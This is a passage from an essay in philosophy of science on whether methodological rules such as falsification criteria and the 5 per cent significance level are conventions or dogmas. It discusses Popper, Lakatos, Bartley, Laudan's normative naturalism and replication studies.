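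Rubin also describes a mixture of the two views, in which researchers test causal theories but assume for the test that nothing else interfered. Many psychologists may have worked like this. He considers the assumption unrealistic, and points out that the same psychologists spend their time studying the factors they assume did not interfere.

Rubin's argument plausibly describes how people might react to a failed replication, but it does not show that psychologists were alarmed because they accepted Popper's philosophy. A simpler explanation is that they had expected most published results to hold up. A reader who knew nothing of Popper would have been disappointed too. Popper expected theories to fail, and he would have allowed researchers to explain a failure by a difference between the studies, provided that this made their theory more testable. He is therefore closer to Lakatos here than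 the contrast between them suggests.

Rubin is right that a failed replication refutes a theory only after researchers have decided what counts as failure. Popper had shown in 1934 that statistical claims need such a decision. Someone who treats p = 0.04 in the first study and p = 0.06 in the second as a success followed by a refutation has overlooked the need for this decision.

### Proposals to move or drop the limit

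In 2016 the American Statistical Association issued a statement on p-values, its first on a matter of statistical practice. It advised against basing scientific conclusions or policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It also noted that a p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true and does not measure the size or importance of an effect.

In *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018), Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed lowering the threshold to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and calling results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". They argued that a p-value near 0.05 is much weaker evidence than people think, even on assumptions that favour the new effect. Later evidence partly supports them. In 103 attempts to repeat published findings, 74 per cent of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, against 28 per cent of those between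 0.005 and 0.05.

The stricter limit requires larger samples. To detect a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time with a power of 80 per cent, we need about 194 tosses at the 5 per cent limit and about 330 at 0.5 per cent, or 70 per cent more. Such an increase may be practical in an online survey but not in a study of a rare disease. Lakens and many co-authors replied in *Justify Your Alpha* (2018) that no single limit suits every study, and researchers should choose their own and explain the choice before they see the data. This follows Neyman and Pearson's advice of 1933. Choosing a limit takes more thought than using a fixed one, and gives researchers another choice they could abuse if nobody checked that they made it before seeing the data.

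Others want no threshold at all. According to *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism*, a single study rarely provides definitive evidence, so even the difference between p < 0.01 and p > 0.2 is a poor guide to which results are strong. Changing the threshold will not fix this. But people still have to decide whether to approve a drug or continue a line of research, so they will need some rule for acting on uncertain evidence, even if they stop calling results significant.

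### Why an open convention still became rigid

In section 10, Popper blamed the positivists' dogmas on their failure to notice that they had adopted conventions. Fisher knew that the 5 per cent level was a convention and said so in print several times. Yet within a few decades, researchers were counting a result as a finding if it reached that level and as a failure if it did not.

Teaching explains part of this. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that textbooks combined Fisher's ideas with Neyman and Pearson's and presented the result as a single method, without mentioning that its inventors disagreed. Students taught this way did not know that anybody had chosen the 5 per cent limit. They took it for a fact about statistics, much as the positivists, in Popper's diagnosis, took their criterion for a fact about meaning.

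But many people knew that the limit was arbitrary and used it anyway. The statistician George Cobb joked that colleges teach 0.05 because scientists and journal editors use it, and that scientists and editors use it because they learned it in college. A doctoral student who sees the circularity still has to publish. In Campus Morning Mail's *Hard to credit though it is, researchers keeping hacking data*, the statistician Adrian Barnett attributes data hacking to the pressure on researchers to keep their jobs and journals' preference for "interesting" results. Pointing out that the limit is a convention changes neither. The student would need editors to change their policy, and each editor may worry that other journals will not follow.

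Popper's proposals pay little attention to this. He asked people to state their rules openly and judge them by their consequences, and critics of the 5 per cent limit have done so for decades. A strict positivist could dismiss objections to the verifiability criterion as meaningless, but critics of the limit could always make their case. If a dogma is a rule beyond criticism, the limit never quite became one, though it survived as a custom because few people could risk abandoning it alone.

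Some of the rigidity is also useful. A threshold that everybody knows in advance prevents researchers from choosing one that suits their results. The harm comes mainly from rewarding results that pass it, and from treating results on one side as true and those on the other as showing nothing.

A field can still change its significance level when enough people agree about the level's purpose. Geneticists who search the whole genome for variants linked to a disease make roughly a million independent comparisons, so at the 5 per cent level they would find about 50,000 false links. In the 2000s, after many reported links had failed to replicate, they adopted a level of 0.00000005, which they got by dividing Fisher's 0.05 by a million.

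## Whether falsificationism rests on dogmas of its own

Geneticists could defend their stricter significance level by pointing to the false links that the old one had let through. Popper needed conventions too, and many critics doubt that he could defend his equally well. On his account, scientists who test a theory have to decide which observation reports to accept and which rules of method to follow. If nobody can give a reason for these decisions, falsificationism rests on dogmas too.

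### Fries's trilemma

A black swan refutes "All swans are white" only if people accept a report of it. Popper took the problem of justifying such reports from the German philosopher Jakob Friedrich Fries (1773–1843). Accepting a report without any reason is dogmatic. If the reason is another statement, people can ask for a reason for that one too, and so on without end. Fries answered that perception can justify the report, so someone may believe it because she has seen the swan. Popper called this psychologism, the attempt to justify statements by states of mind.

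Popper thought experience could not justify even the plainest report, because every report goes beyond what anybody has experienced. Someone who says "Here is a glass of water" implies that the glass would break if she dropped it on stone and that the water would put out a match, though she has seen neither happen. Saying "I see a glass of water" instead doesn't help, because other people can examine the glass more easily than her eyesight or her honesty. Popper added that nobody would defend a step in a proof by reporting how convinced he had felt.

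### Accepting reports by decision

In his answer, Popper concedes something to dogmatism, to the regress and to psychologism. He admits that it is a kind of dogmatism for scientists to stop testing at some basic statement and accept it without further argument, but calls it "innocuous" because they can test the statement further if the need arises. He considers the regress harmless too, since people who are not trying to prove anything do not have to reach the end of it. On psychologism, he grants that experience leads scientists to accept a statement, but denies that it justifies the statement, any more than thumping the table would.

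Basic statements have to be able to contradict a theory, and this determines their form. Let t be the theory that copper expands when heated, r the statement that somebody is heating a certain copper rod, and p the prediction that this rod will expand. Since

(t ∧ r) → p,

anyone who accepts r ∧ ¬p has to reject t. She is then asserting that something observable is happening at a particular place and time. The statement "If there is a swan here, it is white" does not have this form. It follows from "All swans are white", but it is useless as a test, because it is true of every place without a swan. Popper leaves the word "observable" undefined and expects people to learn its use from examples.

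Popper restricts which reports scientists may accept. Anybody who has learned the relevant technique must be able to check a report. A dissenter cannot simply feel doubtful, but must put forward a contradictory report and explain how to test it. Scientists should also accept only reports that bear on a theory they are testing, not isolated ones. If they disagree, they go on testing. If they can never agree, Popper says, the report was not testable.

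These rules were Popper's answer to Neurath, who had allowed scientists to delete an observation report that conflicted with the rest of their system. Popper agreed that any report could be rejected. But without rules for doing so, anyone could save any theory by deleting the reports that contradicted it.

Popper compares scientists' acceptance of a report to a jury's verdict, which depends on rules as well as beliefs. Suppose ten of twelve jurors believe that the accused is guilty. An English court can convict on that majority, but an American court trying a serious crime needs all twelve. The same beliefs lead to different outcomes under different rules, which is why Popper calls the jurors' beliefs motives for the verdict and not justifications of it. The judge then combines the verdict with the law and has to give reasons for the sentence, just as scientists combine an accepted report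 with a theory and draw conclusions by logic.

Popper's comparison of science to trial by jury makes science look less open to correction than it is. According to Popper, critics of a verdict can only ask whether the jurors followed the correct procedure, since nobody can repeat the crime. A chemist who doubts a colleague's report can usually repeat the measurement.

### Lakatos's two falsificationisms

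In his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos distinguished two views that people often confuse. A dogmatic, or naturalistic, falsificationist thinks that theories are fallible but observation is not. He believes that a natural border separates theory from observation, and that facts can prove observation statements. Lakatos rejected both beliefs. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, he relied on a telescope without a good theory of how it worked. Lakatos also argued that only a statement can prove another statement, so an experience cannot prove one.

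A methodological falsificationist accepts all this and says that scientists decide which reports to treat as settled for the time being. Popper's 1934 book takes this view, which Oliva points out Lakatos classed as a kind of conventionalism. The naturalistic version would be open to Popper's criticism in section 10, because its supporters think they have discovered a border that is really a convention.

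Lakatos counted five kinds of decision that a methodological falsificationist must make. Scientists must decide what kinds of report to admit, which particular reports to accept, and how improbable a result must be before it counts against a statistical theory. They must also decide when to assume that nothing else has interfered with an experiment, and when to give up a theory that no observation can refute. Lakatos warned that such decisions can lead scientists badly astray.

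One of his own historical cases shows how. In 1815 the English physician William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists found a value of about 35.5 for chlorine, and in 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, after very careful measurements, declared Prout's idea an illusion. Around 1920 the British physicist Francis Aston sorted chlorine atoms by mass and found two kinds, with masses close to 35 and 37, in a ratio of roughly three to one. The average is

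0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5.

Stas's measurements were good, but the report that his samples were pure chlorine was mistaken, since "pure" meant only that no known chemical process could separate them further. Chemists had adopted this test of purity without thinking of it as a choice, and it led them to reject an idea that was close to the truth.

Lakatos thought scientists could reduce this risk by allowing an appeal, in which they ask whether to revise the report or the theory when the two conflict. He also advised them not to drop a theory until they have a better one. These rules make a single bad decision less harmful, but scientists still have to decide which theory is better.

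### Whether the decisions are arbitrary

Critics often conclude that if scientists' decisions settle the fate of theories, science is arbitrary. Popper answered a similar objection about moral and legal norms in chapter 5 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that people make norms and are responsible for them, but that some norms are still better than others, just as some of the symphonies and mathematical systems people invent are much better than others.

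This is right, but it does not fully answer the objection about observation reports. A court that settled every case by tossing a coin could have strict rules about who tosses it and when. We want a procedure for accepting reports to usually lead people to accept true ones. Popper was reluctant to say that looking at swans does this, because that sounds like justifying reports by experience.

Rowbottom and Bueno, in *Why advocate pancritical rationalism?*, argue that a critical rationalist may accept that some procedures track the truth, even if she cannot show which ones do. A thermometer may be accurate before anybody has checked it. Similarly, it may be right to accept a report of a black swan because people with normal sight can tell black from white, even if they cannot prove it. Alan Musgrave, a former student of Popper's, says that we may reasonably believe what we perceive unless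 it has failed to withstand criticism. Both views give experience a larger role than Popper did, and I see no reason for a falsificationist to object.

The Swedish philosopher Gunnar Andersson proposes treating observation reports as hypotheses, so that anyone who doubts a report can test further predictions derived from it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also regards Popper's rules of method as unnecessary, because every conflict between theory and observation poses a problem that people may respond to as they think best. The encyclopedia objects that this leaves out the most important question, how to improve our methods of criticism.

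Dierig thinks that falsificationists need not rely on stipulation when they separate science from non-science, accept basic statements or treat laws as open to refutation. The case is clearest for basic statements. A stipulation cannot be false, but Stas's report that he had pure chlorine was false, so it seems better to say that chemists conjectured it than that they stipulated it. A refutation would then be a conjecture as well, because it depends on the report being true. Someone still has to decide when to stop testing, but that decision is about what to do next and does not make the report true.

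### Using one convention to forbid another

Oliva raises the problem of a "conventionalist circle" in Popper's rules. Popper admits that the only way to avoid conventionalism about laws is to decide not to use its methods. He therefore relies on a convention about method to forbid treating theories as conventions. Oliva thinks this gives Popper's rules an authority they have not earned, since Popper uses them as if they were demands of reason, although he says they are not.

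I don't think the circle is vicious. A town council can vote that engineers, not the council, will decide whether a bridge is safe. Using a vote to limit voting is not inconsistent. The council can repeal this arrangement, and it can justify the arrangement by saying that votes do not affect whether a bridge will hold. Popper can likewise say that stipulating a theory does not affect what happens in an experiment. But this reason will persuade only people who want to find out what happens in experiments, and Popper had already conceded that Dingler wanted something else.

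Oliva also criticises Popper's comparison of science with chess. The American philosopher John Searle distinguished rules that create an activity from rules that regulate one that already exists. Checkmate exists only because of the rules of chess, whereas people ate dinner before there were table manners. Since people also practised science before anyone proposed rules for it, Oliva concludes that Popper's rules regulate science rather than create it, which would make science less like a game than Popper suggests.

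Schramm draws a related distinction in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist 'Induction'* between rules that define a game and rules for playing it well. A player who moves a rook diagonally is not playing chess, while a player who needlessly gives away her queen is playing it badly. Advice about keeping the queen rests on claims about how people win, and these can be false. Schramm complains that Popper never makes clear which kind of rule he means.

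I think Popper's two sample rules differ on this point. He says that someone who counts a statement as finally verified retires from the game, which sounds like breaking a rule of chess. But a physicist who drops a well-tested hypothesis without good reason is still doing physics, only carelessly. To explain what is wrong with this, we have to mention what she is likely to lose.

Oliva also reports the philosopher G. L. Pandit's objection that Popper is intolerant. If rules of method are a matter of decision, people should be free to choose inductive ones, yet Pandit thinks Popper would exclude those who do from science. The objection goes slightly too far. Popper excludes people who treat statements as finally verified, which many believers in induction do not do. Carnap, for example, held by 1936 that scientists can never completely verify any statement. Adopting a convention also doesn't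 require people to tolerate every alternative, just as a country that chooses to drive on the left cannot let some drivers keep to the right.

But laboratories, unlike drivers on a shared road, can follow different methods without colliding. Popper sometimes forgot this. Oliva quotes passages in which Popper dismisses holism, the attempt to study a society as a whole, because it violates the principles of scientific method. By his own account, he should have said that it violates the principles he was proposing. He had criticized the positivists for the same mistake, and the charge against him seems fair here.

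### Maxwell's demand for a reason

Maxwell (1972), in *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method*, asks why we should expect Popper's rules to serve the aims of science better than any others. He is not much troubled by cases in which scientists did well to break the rules, because a good long-term strategy often requires short-term exceptions. He thinks the real problem is that Popper never gives a reason for the strategy.

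Maxwell considers four aims that Popper might have in mind:

- to propose and reject theories according to Popper's rules
- to propose and refute theories with more and more content, each explaining everything its predecessors explained
- to do this with theories that also correctly predict new phenomena before somebody refutes them
- to find theories that come closer and closer to the truth

If the only aim of science is to follow Popper's rules, scientists who follow them achieve it automatically. But then we have no reason to value their theories more than the moves in any other game. The more ambitious aims would give us such a reason, but for each one Popper has to explain why his rules are a good way to achieve it.

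Maxwell argues that Popper cannot explain why following his rules should bring scientists closer to the truth. Suppose two theories conflict. Supporters of one have patched it for years without predicting anything new, while the other keeps making successful predictions. Under Popper's rules, scientists should keep the successful theory. But if they had kept the patched one, they would have counted the other as refuted, because the two conflict. The universe might be built so that the most successful research leads us ever deeper into error. Maxwell says that Popper has no grounds for excluding this possibility unless he infers truth from past success, which would be induction.

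Maxwell expects Popper to answer that the choice of rules is a conjecture open to criticism. But Maxwell thinks Popper's position gives critics no basis for judging it, because no result would favour one conjecture about the rules over another. Maxwell's remedy is to make the search for explanations a fundamental aim of science.

Part of this demand is too strong. If Hume was right, a believer in induction cannot rule out the misleading universe either, except by assuming that past success is a guide to the future. But Maxwell is right that Popper cannot derive the value of science from the rules alone.

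### What Gadenne offers in reply

The German philosopher Volker Gadenne tries to supply the missing reason in *Methodological Rules, Rationality, and Truth* (2006). He remarks that most people, including critical rationalists, dislike being criticised, so a bare command to be critical would be unconvincing, and criticism must bring some gain that makes up for the trouble. He interprets rules of method as advice of the form "in situation S, use method M to achieve aim A", and takes the aim of science to be true theories that explain a great deal.

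Gadenne then compares three ways of doing research. Scientists can gather data and fit a theory to them. They can test a theory by any prediction that follows from it. Or they can test a prediction that follows from one theory and contradicts a rival, as Eddington did during the eclipse of 1919. Gadenne prefers the last method because any result will count against at least one of the theories, whereas an ordinary test may count against neither.

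We can state the advantage more exactly for a simple case. Suppose there are ten rival theories, one of them is true, and all the observation reports are correct. Each test between two surviving theories eliminates at least one and never eliminates the true one, so at most nine tests will leave only the true theory. This reason for the rule does not depend on past success.

But the reason depends on the assumptions. If the true theory is not among the ten, the same tests may leave a false theory standing or eliminate all of them. If a report is wrong, as with chlorine, a test may eliminate the true theory. Gadenne accepts that his claim about the method could be false, so he treats it as a hypothesis. He concludes that rules of method are not mere conventions, if a "convention" is something nobody can rationally assess. But Popper had always said that people can argue about conventions, so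 he did not use the word in that sense.

Not all of Popper's followers accept Gadenne's help. David Miller, the best-known defender of a strict version of Popper's view, denies that following the rules improves people's chances of getting nearer to the truth. Gadenne suggests calling a position like this "critical irrationalism", because its defenders recommend a method for reaching an aim but refuse to assume that the method helps.

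Schramm adds that even if the method worked, that would not be enough to make following it rational. A scientist who tested her theories severely because a fortune teller had told her to might make discoveries, but we would not call her rational. He thinks she needs good reasons to believe in the method, and that Popper's later followers have given up the means of providing them.

Some recent interpreters defend Popper differently, reading his rules less as a code than as advice to a reasoner of good intellectual character, who looks for criticism, takes it seriously and doesn't use tricks to escape it. This reading fits the rule against ad hoc rescues well, because no formula tells us exactly when a rescue is ad hoc, but an honest scientist may still recognise one. It also explains how the rules can be flexible without being arbitrary. But we still need to know why a scientist should have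 these traits. The natural answer is that they help her find mistakes, and the defence then relies on a claim like Gadenne's.

### Bartley and the decision for reason

The same problem arises for rationality in general. In *The Open Society*, Popper admitted that nobody can argue a person into listening to arguments. He concluded that a rationalist begins with a decision that reason cannot support, which he described as faith in reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he connected this decision with sympathy for other people.

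The American philosopher William Bartley, who had been Popper's student, saw that this gave religious believers an easy defence. If rationalists start from a commitment they cannot justify, they can hardly object when Christians do the same. Bartley thought the mistake was to look for a justification at all. A person who believes only what she can prove breaks her own rule, because she cannot prove that she ought to follow it. But a person who holds all her beliefs open to criticism can hold that policy open to criticism too, so she need not exempt anything. Bartley called this comprehensively critical rationalism.

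John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, objected that Bartley could not lose. If critics found no fault in his view, it survived, and if they found one, they confirmed his claim that it was open to criticism. According to the encyclopedia, however, finding a fault would defeat the view, because being open to criticism is only a minimum requirement and nobody should keep a theory after someone has shown that it is wrong.

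The philosopher Deborah Mayo distinguishes between rules that endorse themselves and rules that are self-sealing. A rule is self-sealing if the only test of it is the rule itself, so that it would pass even if it were false. She imagines a handbook of all the books in print whose first page tells readers to trust it. The handbook endorses itself, but we can still find out whether its editors checked with publishers, or compare it with a sloppy handbook that makes the same claim. Mayo makes this point against Musgrave, who had conceded that he could defend critical rationalism only with a circular argument.

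On this distinction, a strict supporter of the verifiability criterion had a self-sealing rule, because he could call every objection to it meaningless. Bartley's rule applies to itself but is not self-sealing, because a critic could still argue against it, for example by showing that people who question all their beliefs become unable to act.

Popper moved in Bartley's direction. He came to treat criticism in general, and not only refutation by observation, as the mark of a rational attitude. On this view, people can also discuss metaphysics and rules of method rationally. Schramm, who regrets the change, says Popper rewrote a section of his *Postscript* around 1980 under Bartley's "harmful influence". In it, Popper maintained that we can have critical reasons for preferring a theory, but never positive reasons that justify it.

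Even Bartley cannot persuade someone who ignores all arguments. But Joseph Agassi, another of Popper's students, doubts that anyone has to choose reason from outside it. He says that we all think rationally to some extent, as we all see to some extent, and can use our methods to improve those methods. This seems to describe most people better than Popper's view that we adopt reason by a decision. A farmer can check whether a new seed gives more grain without ever having committed himself to reason.

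### What makes a convention harmless

Popper called the acceptance of basic statements harmless because scientists can test them again. But the possibility of retesting in principle isn't enough to make it harmless, because people can in principle reopen almost any question. Judging by the cases so far, three things matter in practice: whether people know they have adopted a convention, whether anyone is in a position to reopen it, and whether people have said in advance under what circumstances they would reopen it.

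| Convention | Known to be one? | Who can reopen it? | Stated occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting an observation report, as Popper describes it | Yes | Anyone who has learned the technique | Somebody offers a testable report that contradicts it |
| The strict verifiability criterion | No | Nobody, as long as its supporters call objections meaningless | None |
| Calling a substance pure if chemists cannot separate it | Hardly | Anyone with another way to separate it | None |
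| The 5 per cent significance level | Often | Editors acting together, but rarely one researcher | None |
| Popper's supreme rule | Yes | Anyone who joins the discussion | Only a general one: scientists find that it does not suit their aims |

The significance level is the most instructive case, because it became rigid even though many people knew it was a convention. They had no easy way to depart from it and no agreed reason to reconsider it.

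The case of chlorine is a reason not to make too much of the three conditions. Chemists had barely noticed their convention about purity and had not said when they would reconsider it, yet physicists overturned it. But this took a century, from Prout's suggestion to Aston's measurements, and Aston was not trying to settle what chemists should mean by "pure". A convention that fails the conditions may still be overturned, but people then have to wait for someone to find its faults by chance.

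Popper's supreme rule, that no other rule may protect a statement from falsification, is less dogmatic than the verifiability criterion because he proposed it openly and invited people to argue about it. He asked scientists to judge the rule by whether it served their aims, but its weakness is that he did not say what they would have to find before he gave it up. A chemist who reports a melting point, by contrast, can say which measurement would make her withdraw the report.

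## The reply that rules of method can be tested

The chemist's example suggests a reply to Popper, who feared that people stop criticising a rule once they take it for a fact. The chemist takes her melting point for a fact, yet she would give it up after one good contrary measurement. People revise factual claims all the time, often more readily than their principles. So a philosopher can agree with Popper that rules of method turn into dogmas and still recommend the opposite remedy, which is to treat the rules as ordinary factual claims, say what evidence would refute them, and look for that evidence.

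The journal editor who announced that science accepts only repeated results went wrong by letting nothing count against her statement. If she had said that journals with her policy publish fewer false findings than other journals, her colleagues could have checked the claim and might have found it false.

### Rules with a hidden "if"

In 1969 Quine started from the failure of Carnap's earlier attempt to rebuild all our talk about the world from reports of experience and logic. He suggested that philosophers instead study how people actually get from what reaches their senses, such as patterns of light on the eye, to a theory of the world. That study belongs to psychology. Using one science to explain how we come to have any is circular, but Quine did not mind, because he had given up trying to prove science sound from outside.

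A psychologist can explain both a gambler's faith in lucky numbers and an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse without telling us whom to trust. Some readers therefore think Quine gave up rules altogether. Sankey (2020) notes in *Laudan, Intuition and Normative Naturalism* that other passages suggest the opposite. In *Pursuit of Truth*, for example, Quine remarks that, according to science itself, we learn about the world only through our senses, and that this finding warns us against telepaths. The rule "do not consult telepaths" then rests on a factual claim that experiments could overturn.

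From 1987 Laudan developed this idea into a theory of scientific method that he called normative naturalism. A command such as "avoid ad hoc hypotheses" is neither true nor false, but Laudan thought that its usual wording leaves out the aim. In full, the rule says that if you want very risky theories, you ought to avoid ad hoc hypotheses. Sankey (1996), in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*, explains that such a rule depends on a correlation between using a method and reaching a result, and that the comparison with other methods matters. Write P(e | m) for the chance of reaching aim e by method m. The rule is then sound if

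P(e | m) > P(e | n)

for every rival method n that people could use instead. A method that seldom works may still be the right one to recommend if all the others work less often.

Laudan's own example does not show this very well. If "ad hoc" means, as it does for Popper, that a hypothesis adds no testability, and "risky" means highly testable, the rule is nearly true by definition and there is little to check. The philosopher Matthias Kaiser objected in 1991 that rules of method may be analytic, that is, true by the meaning of their words alone. Schmaus (1996), in *The Empirical Character of Methodological Rules*, replies that even if they are, in practice people will have empirical grounds for accepting them. This seems right for more ambitious versions of the rule. Definitions alone cannot show whether scientists who avoid ad hoc repairs go on to predict more new phenomena.

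Drug trials, which Laudan also discussed, are a better example. Doctors once tested a drug by giving it to some patients and not to others. They then learned that patients often report feeling better simply because they think they are being treated, so they began giving the comparison group a dummy pill. When they learned that their own expectations could also affect what they recorded, they arranged not to know which patients had received the drug. Their aim stayed the same, but these two discoveries about people gave them reasons to change their method.

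### Theories, methods and aims

Laudan also wanted to explain how scientists settle disagreements. He thought philosophers had usually pictured a hierarchy of facts, methods and aims. Scientists who disagree about a fact appeal to a method they share, and if they disagree about the method, they ask which one better serves a shared aim. If they disagree about aims, they have nothing higher to appeal to, and the dispute begins to look like a difference of taste. Popper was in this position in 1934, when he admitted that he could not argue Dingler out of wanting absolute certainty.

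In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan replaced the ladder with a net, which he called the reticulated model. Facts can count against a method, as in the drug trials. Scientists also have reason to doubt an aim if they find that none of their methods could ever reach it, or if a theory implies that it is impossible. Freedman's *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism* (2006) describes how scientists using this model keep one or two of the three (theories, methods and aims) fixed while they revise the rest. They can eventually replace all three, but not at the same time.

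Laudan's main test for an aim is whether anyone could achieve it. It is unreasonable to aim to be in two places at once, for example, because nobody can. This gives Laudan an argument against Dingler that Popper did not have. If no method in physics yields certainty, it is unreasonable to demand certainty from physics. Dingler could answer that we can have certainty by stipulating the laws, but he would then have to explain what stipulated laws are good for.

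The test also excludes aims that many people think respectable. Laudan argued that true theories are an unrealisable aim, because even if we found one we could not tell that we had. This would rule out the aim Gadenne gave to Popper's rules. Freedman thinks the test is too strict. We do not normally call people irrational for working towards world peace, or for resolving never to fight with their mothers, even if they are bound to fall short. She is probably right, since someone who gets halfway to an impossible aim may have achieved a good deal.

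### Judging methodologies by the history of science

Lakatos had already proposed testing methodologies against evidence, partly to criticise Popper. He suggested collecting leading scientists' judgements about which past episodes were good science, and then checking whether a methodology agrees with them. If it condemns much of what the best scientists admire, that counts against it, much as conflict with accepted observations counts against a theory. Lakatos thought that Popper's methodology did badly on this test. For example, leading scientists do not think astronomers were foolish to keep Newton's theory after Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

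Laudan used a similar test in 1977, but relied on what he called the "pre-analytic intuitions" of scientifically educated people about only a few clear cases. One was that by 1800 it was rational to prefer Newton's mechanics to Aristotle's. A theory of method inconsistent with this judgment would fail the test.

Popper's objection to the naturalistic view applies to both versions, because someone has to decide which scientists belong to the élite, or what counts as a scientific education. The philosopher Janet Kourany added in 1982 that people may get these intuitions from their education in science, in which case the intuitions are not neutral evidence.

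Laudan abandoned the test in 1986, in a reply to the philosopher Daniel Garber. Sankey reports several reasons:

- If the only support for a theory of method is that it fits our intuitions, we cannot use it to criticise those intuitions.
- People's intuitions about good science differ, so appealing to them will not settle a dispute.
- Even if everybody agreed about the cases, several conflicting theories of method might fit all of them.

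A year later he added that the test confuses whether a past scientist behaved rationally with whether her method works. Only the first depends on her aims and beliefs, which may be unlike ours. An alchemist may have tried sensibly to make gold, given what he believed, using a method that could never succeed.

After this change, Laudan still needed history, but now to learn what happened when people used a certain method and whether they achieved the aim they used it for. He no longer asked whether experts approve of what Newton did.

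Popper, who did not regard methodology as an empirical discipline, rejected both kinds of historical test. Some of his former students had claimed that the history of science refutes his views. In a 1982 introduction to *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) replied that they had misunderstood both the history and his methodology. He listed at least nineteen refutations that had led to important new theories, including Galileo's refutation of Aristotle's theory of motion, Lavoisier's refutation of the theory that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston, and Carl Anderson's discovery of the positron in 1932. He said he had chosen the examples "almost at random" and relied mainly on his memory.

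The list is a good answer to anyone who thinks that refutations play no part in science, but it does not show that scientists should follow Popper's rules, because it contains only refutations that led to something better. To test the rules, one would also have to count the scientists who dropped a good theory too early, and those who were right to ignore an awkward result, as physicists were when they set aside Miller's measurements on Mount Wilson. Popper did not attempt this, and by his own account he had no need to. But if the history of science cannot count against his methodology, it is hard to see how history can support it.

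### Whether the aims are still a matter of decision

Laudan may be right that we can test whether a method serves an aim, but critics have asked where the aims come from. The philosopher Harvey Siegel granted that research can show that an aim is unrealisable, but denied that it can show "that a utopian aim ought not to be pursued". This is close to Popper's position in 1934 that we argue about rules by their consequences but choose the purpose by decision.

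Freedman defends Laudan by pointing out that scientists do criticise each other's aims as unrealisable. A naturalist can find this standard in scientific practice and adopt it because scientists use it, so she takes her prescriptions directly from her descriptions. Freedman acknowledges the objection that "nature cannot tell us how to carve nature up", since a survey of practice will turn up many standards and the naturalist needs some way to choose among them. Freedman answers that the naturalist has nothing to go on except the standards she has found.

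This is more clearly open to Popper's argument about who counts as a scientist than anything in Laudan. Semmelweis's case for disinfecting hands was closer to Laudan's approach, because Semmelweis compared practices by their results, but it also depended on a shared aim.

Doppelt (1990), in *The Naturalist Conception of Methodological Standards in Science*, doubts that all rules are means to an end. He thinks that some are foundational standards, which define what a community of scientists counts as evidence, proof or explanation. For a mathematician, for example, having a proof is a large part of what knowing a theorem means, rather than just a promising way to gain mathematical knowledge. If Doppelt is right, we cannot always fill in Laudan's "if" with an aim that is independent of the rule. In his view, scientists defend such standards by showing that they fit the rest of their judgements.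 Popper would have called the standards stipulations and asked whether the scientists recognised them as such.

Schmaus offers Laudan a limited solution. He thinks that rules get their force only when we treat both the methods and the aims of research as serving practical concerns. Doctors have reason to conceal who gets the drug because they want to know what it does, and they want to know that so they can cure people, a goal hardly anyone will ask them to justify. But the resulting rules hold only in particular contexts, so the doctors have learned nothing about scientific method in general. Physicists who study distant galaxies also have no obvious practical concern like this, and somebody still has to decide what they are trying to achieve.

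### Relativism and the regress

The philosopher John Worrall objected that Laudan had left no principle for judging theories fixed. If scientists can revise all of these principles, Worrall argued, there is no neutral standpoint from which to say that science has progressed. We can say only that it has progressed by our current standards, and people with other standards could say the opposite with equal justification. Worrall concluded that some core principles must stay the same throughout the history of science.

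Laudan replied that this does not help, because even if people had always tested theories in the same way, a relativist could still ask what justifies that way. A village that has consulted the same oracle for a thousand years has a very stable method, but we would still want to know how often the oracle is right. According to Sankey, Laudan's answer is that the evidence can support one set of methods better than another. If our methods reach our aims more reliably than the old ones did, we can say we have made progress, even though no rule has lasted throughout. But this answers Worrall only where people agree on the aims.

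Worrall then pointed out that evidence for a method needs evidence too, and so on without end. He thought that sooner or later "we must stop arguing and 'dogmatically' assert certain basic principles of rationality". This is the regress that Popper took from Hume, applied to rules of method. Worrall stopped it by a decision, as Popper had stopped the regress of observation reports.

Laudan hoped to stop it with a principle that nobody would dispute. The principle is that if one kind of action has consistently promoted an aim in the past and its rivals have not, we should assume that it is more likely to promote that aim in the future. He believed that everyone, including Popper's followers, accepted this, and he argued that if it is unsound, no general rule is sound. But the principle is inductive, so a strict Popperian such as Miller would reject it. Laudan also cannot rely on universal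 agreement because, as Sankey remarks, the whole of methodology might be mistaken. Sankey's remark adapts Popper's reply to Reichenbach about the whole of science.

Sankey defends Laudan by rejecting the sceptic's demand for a higher standard of justification than the ones scientists use in research. Scientists do not try to meet such a standard, and he sees no reason why philosophers should. Anyone who demands it, he argues, has changed the ordinary meaning of "justified". He adds that Laudan's principle is open to revision, since it depends on whether induction happens to be reliable.

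The principle could fail. If methods with a good record regularly failed from tomorrow onwards, the principle would imply that we should stop trusting good records. But if it keeps working, its success gives us a reason to rely on it only if we already accept it. It resembles Mayo's handbook, which contains an instruction to trust it, except that a reader could check the handbook with its publisher, and we have no independent way to check the principle. Most people will accept the principle anyway, and they would be unwise not to, but as Worrall said, this is still a choice to stop asking for reasons at this point.

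Freedman accepts that naturalism leads to relativism but argues that this relativism is mild. Within a community that shares standards, we can still distinguish good reasons for changing a theory from bad ones, and what a scientist thinks is rational from what is rational by her community's standards. We lose only the ability to rank communities whose standards conflict. That loss may be small where the communities have different aims. It is larger where they share an aim and one is bad at achieving it, but then Laudan's comparison of methods still works, so the relativism does not apply.

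### What counts as a successful replication

Research on how scientists work lets us try both views on a real case. To test the rule that anyone who wants reliable findings should trust those of experienced research teams, we need to know how often other researchers get the same result when they repeat a study. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the 270 researchers of the Open Science Collaboration reported such figures for 100 psychology studies they had repeated.

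They found that the strength of the original evidence predicted success better than the experience and expertise of the teams. This is a finding about method of just the kind Laudan had in mind, and it could have come out the other way. But the researchers also wrote that "there is no single standard for evaluating replication success", and reported several measures:

- By statistical significance, 36 per cent of the replications succeeded.
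- By the judgement of the teams that carried out the replications, 39 per cent did.
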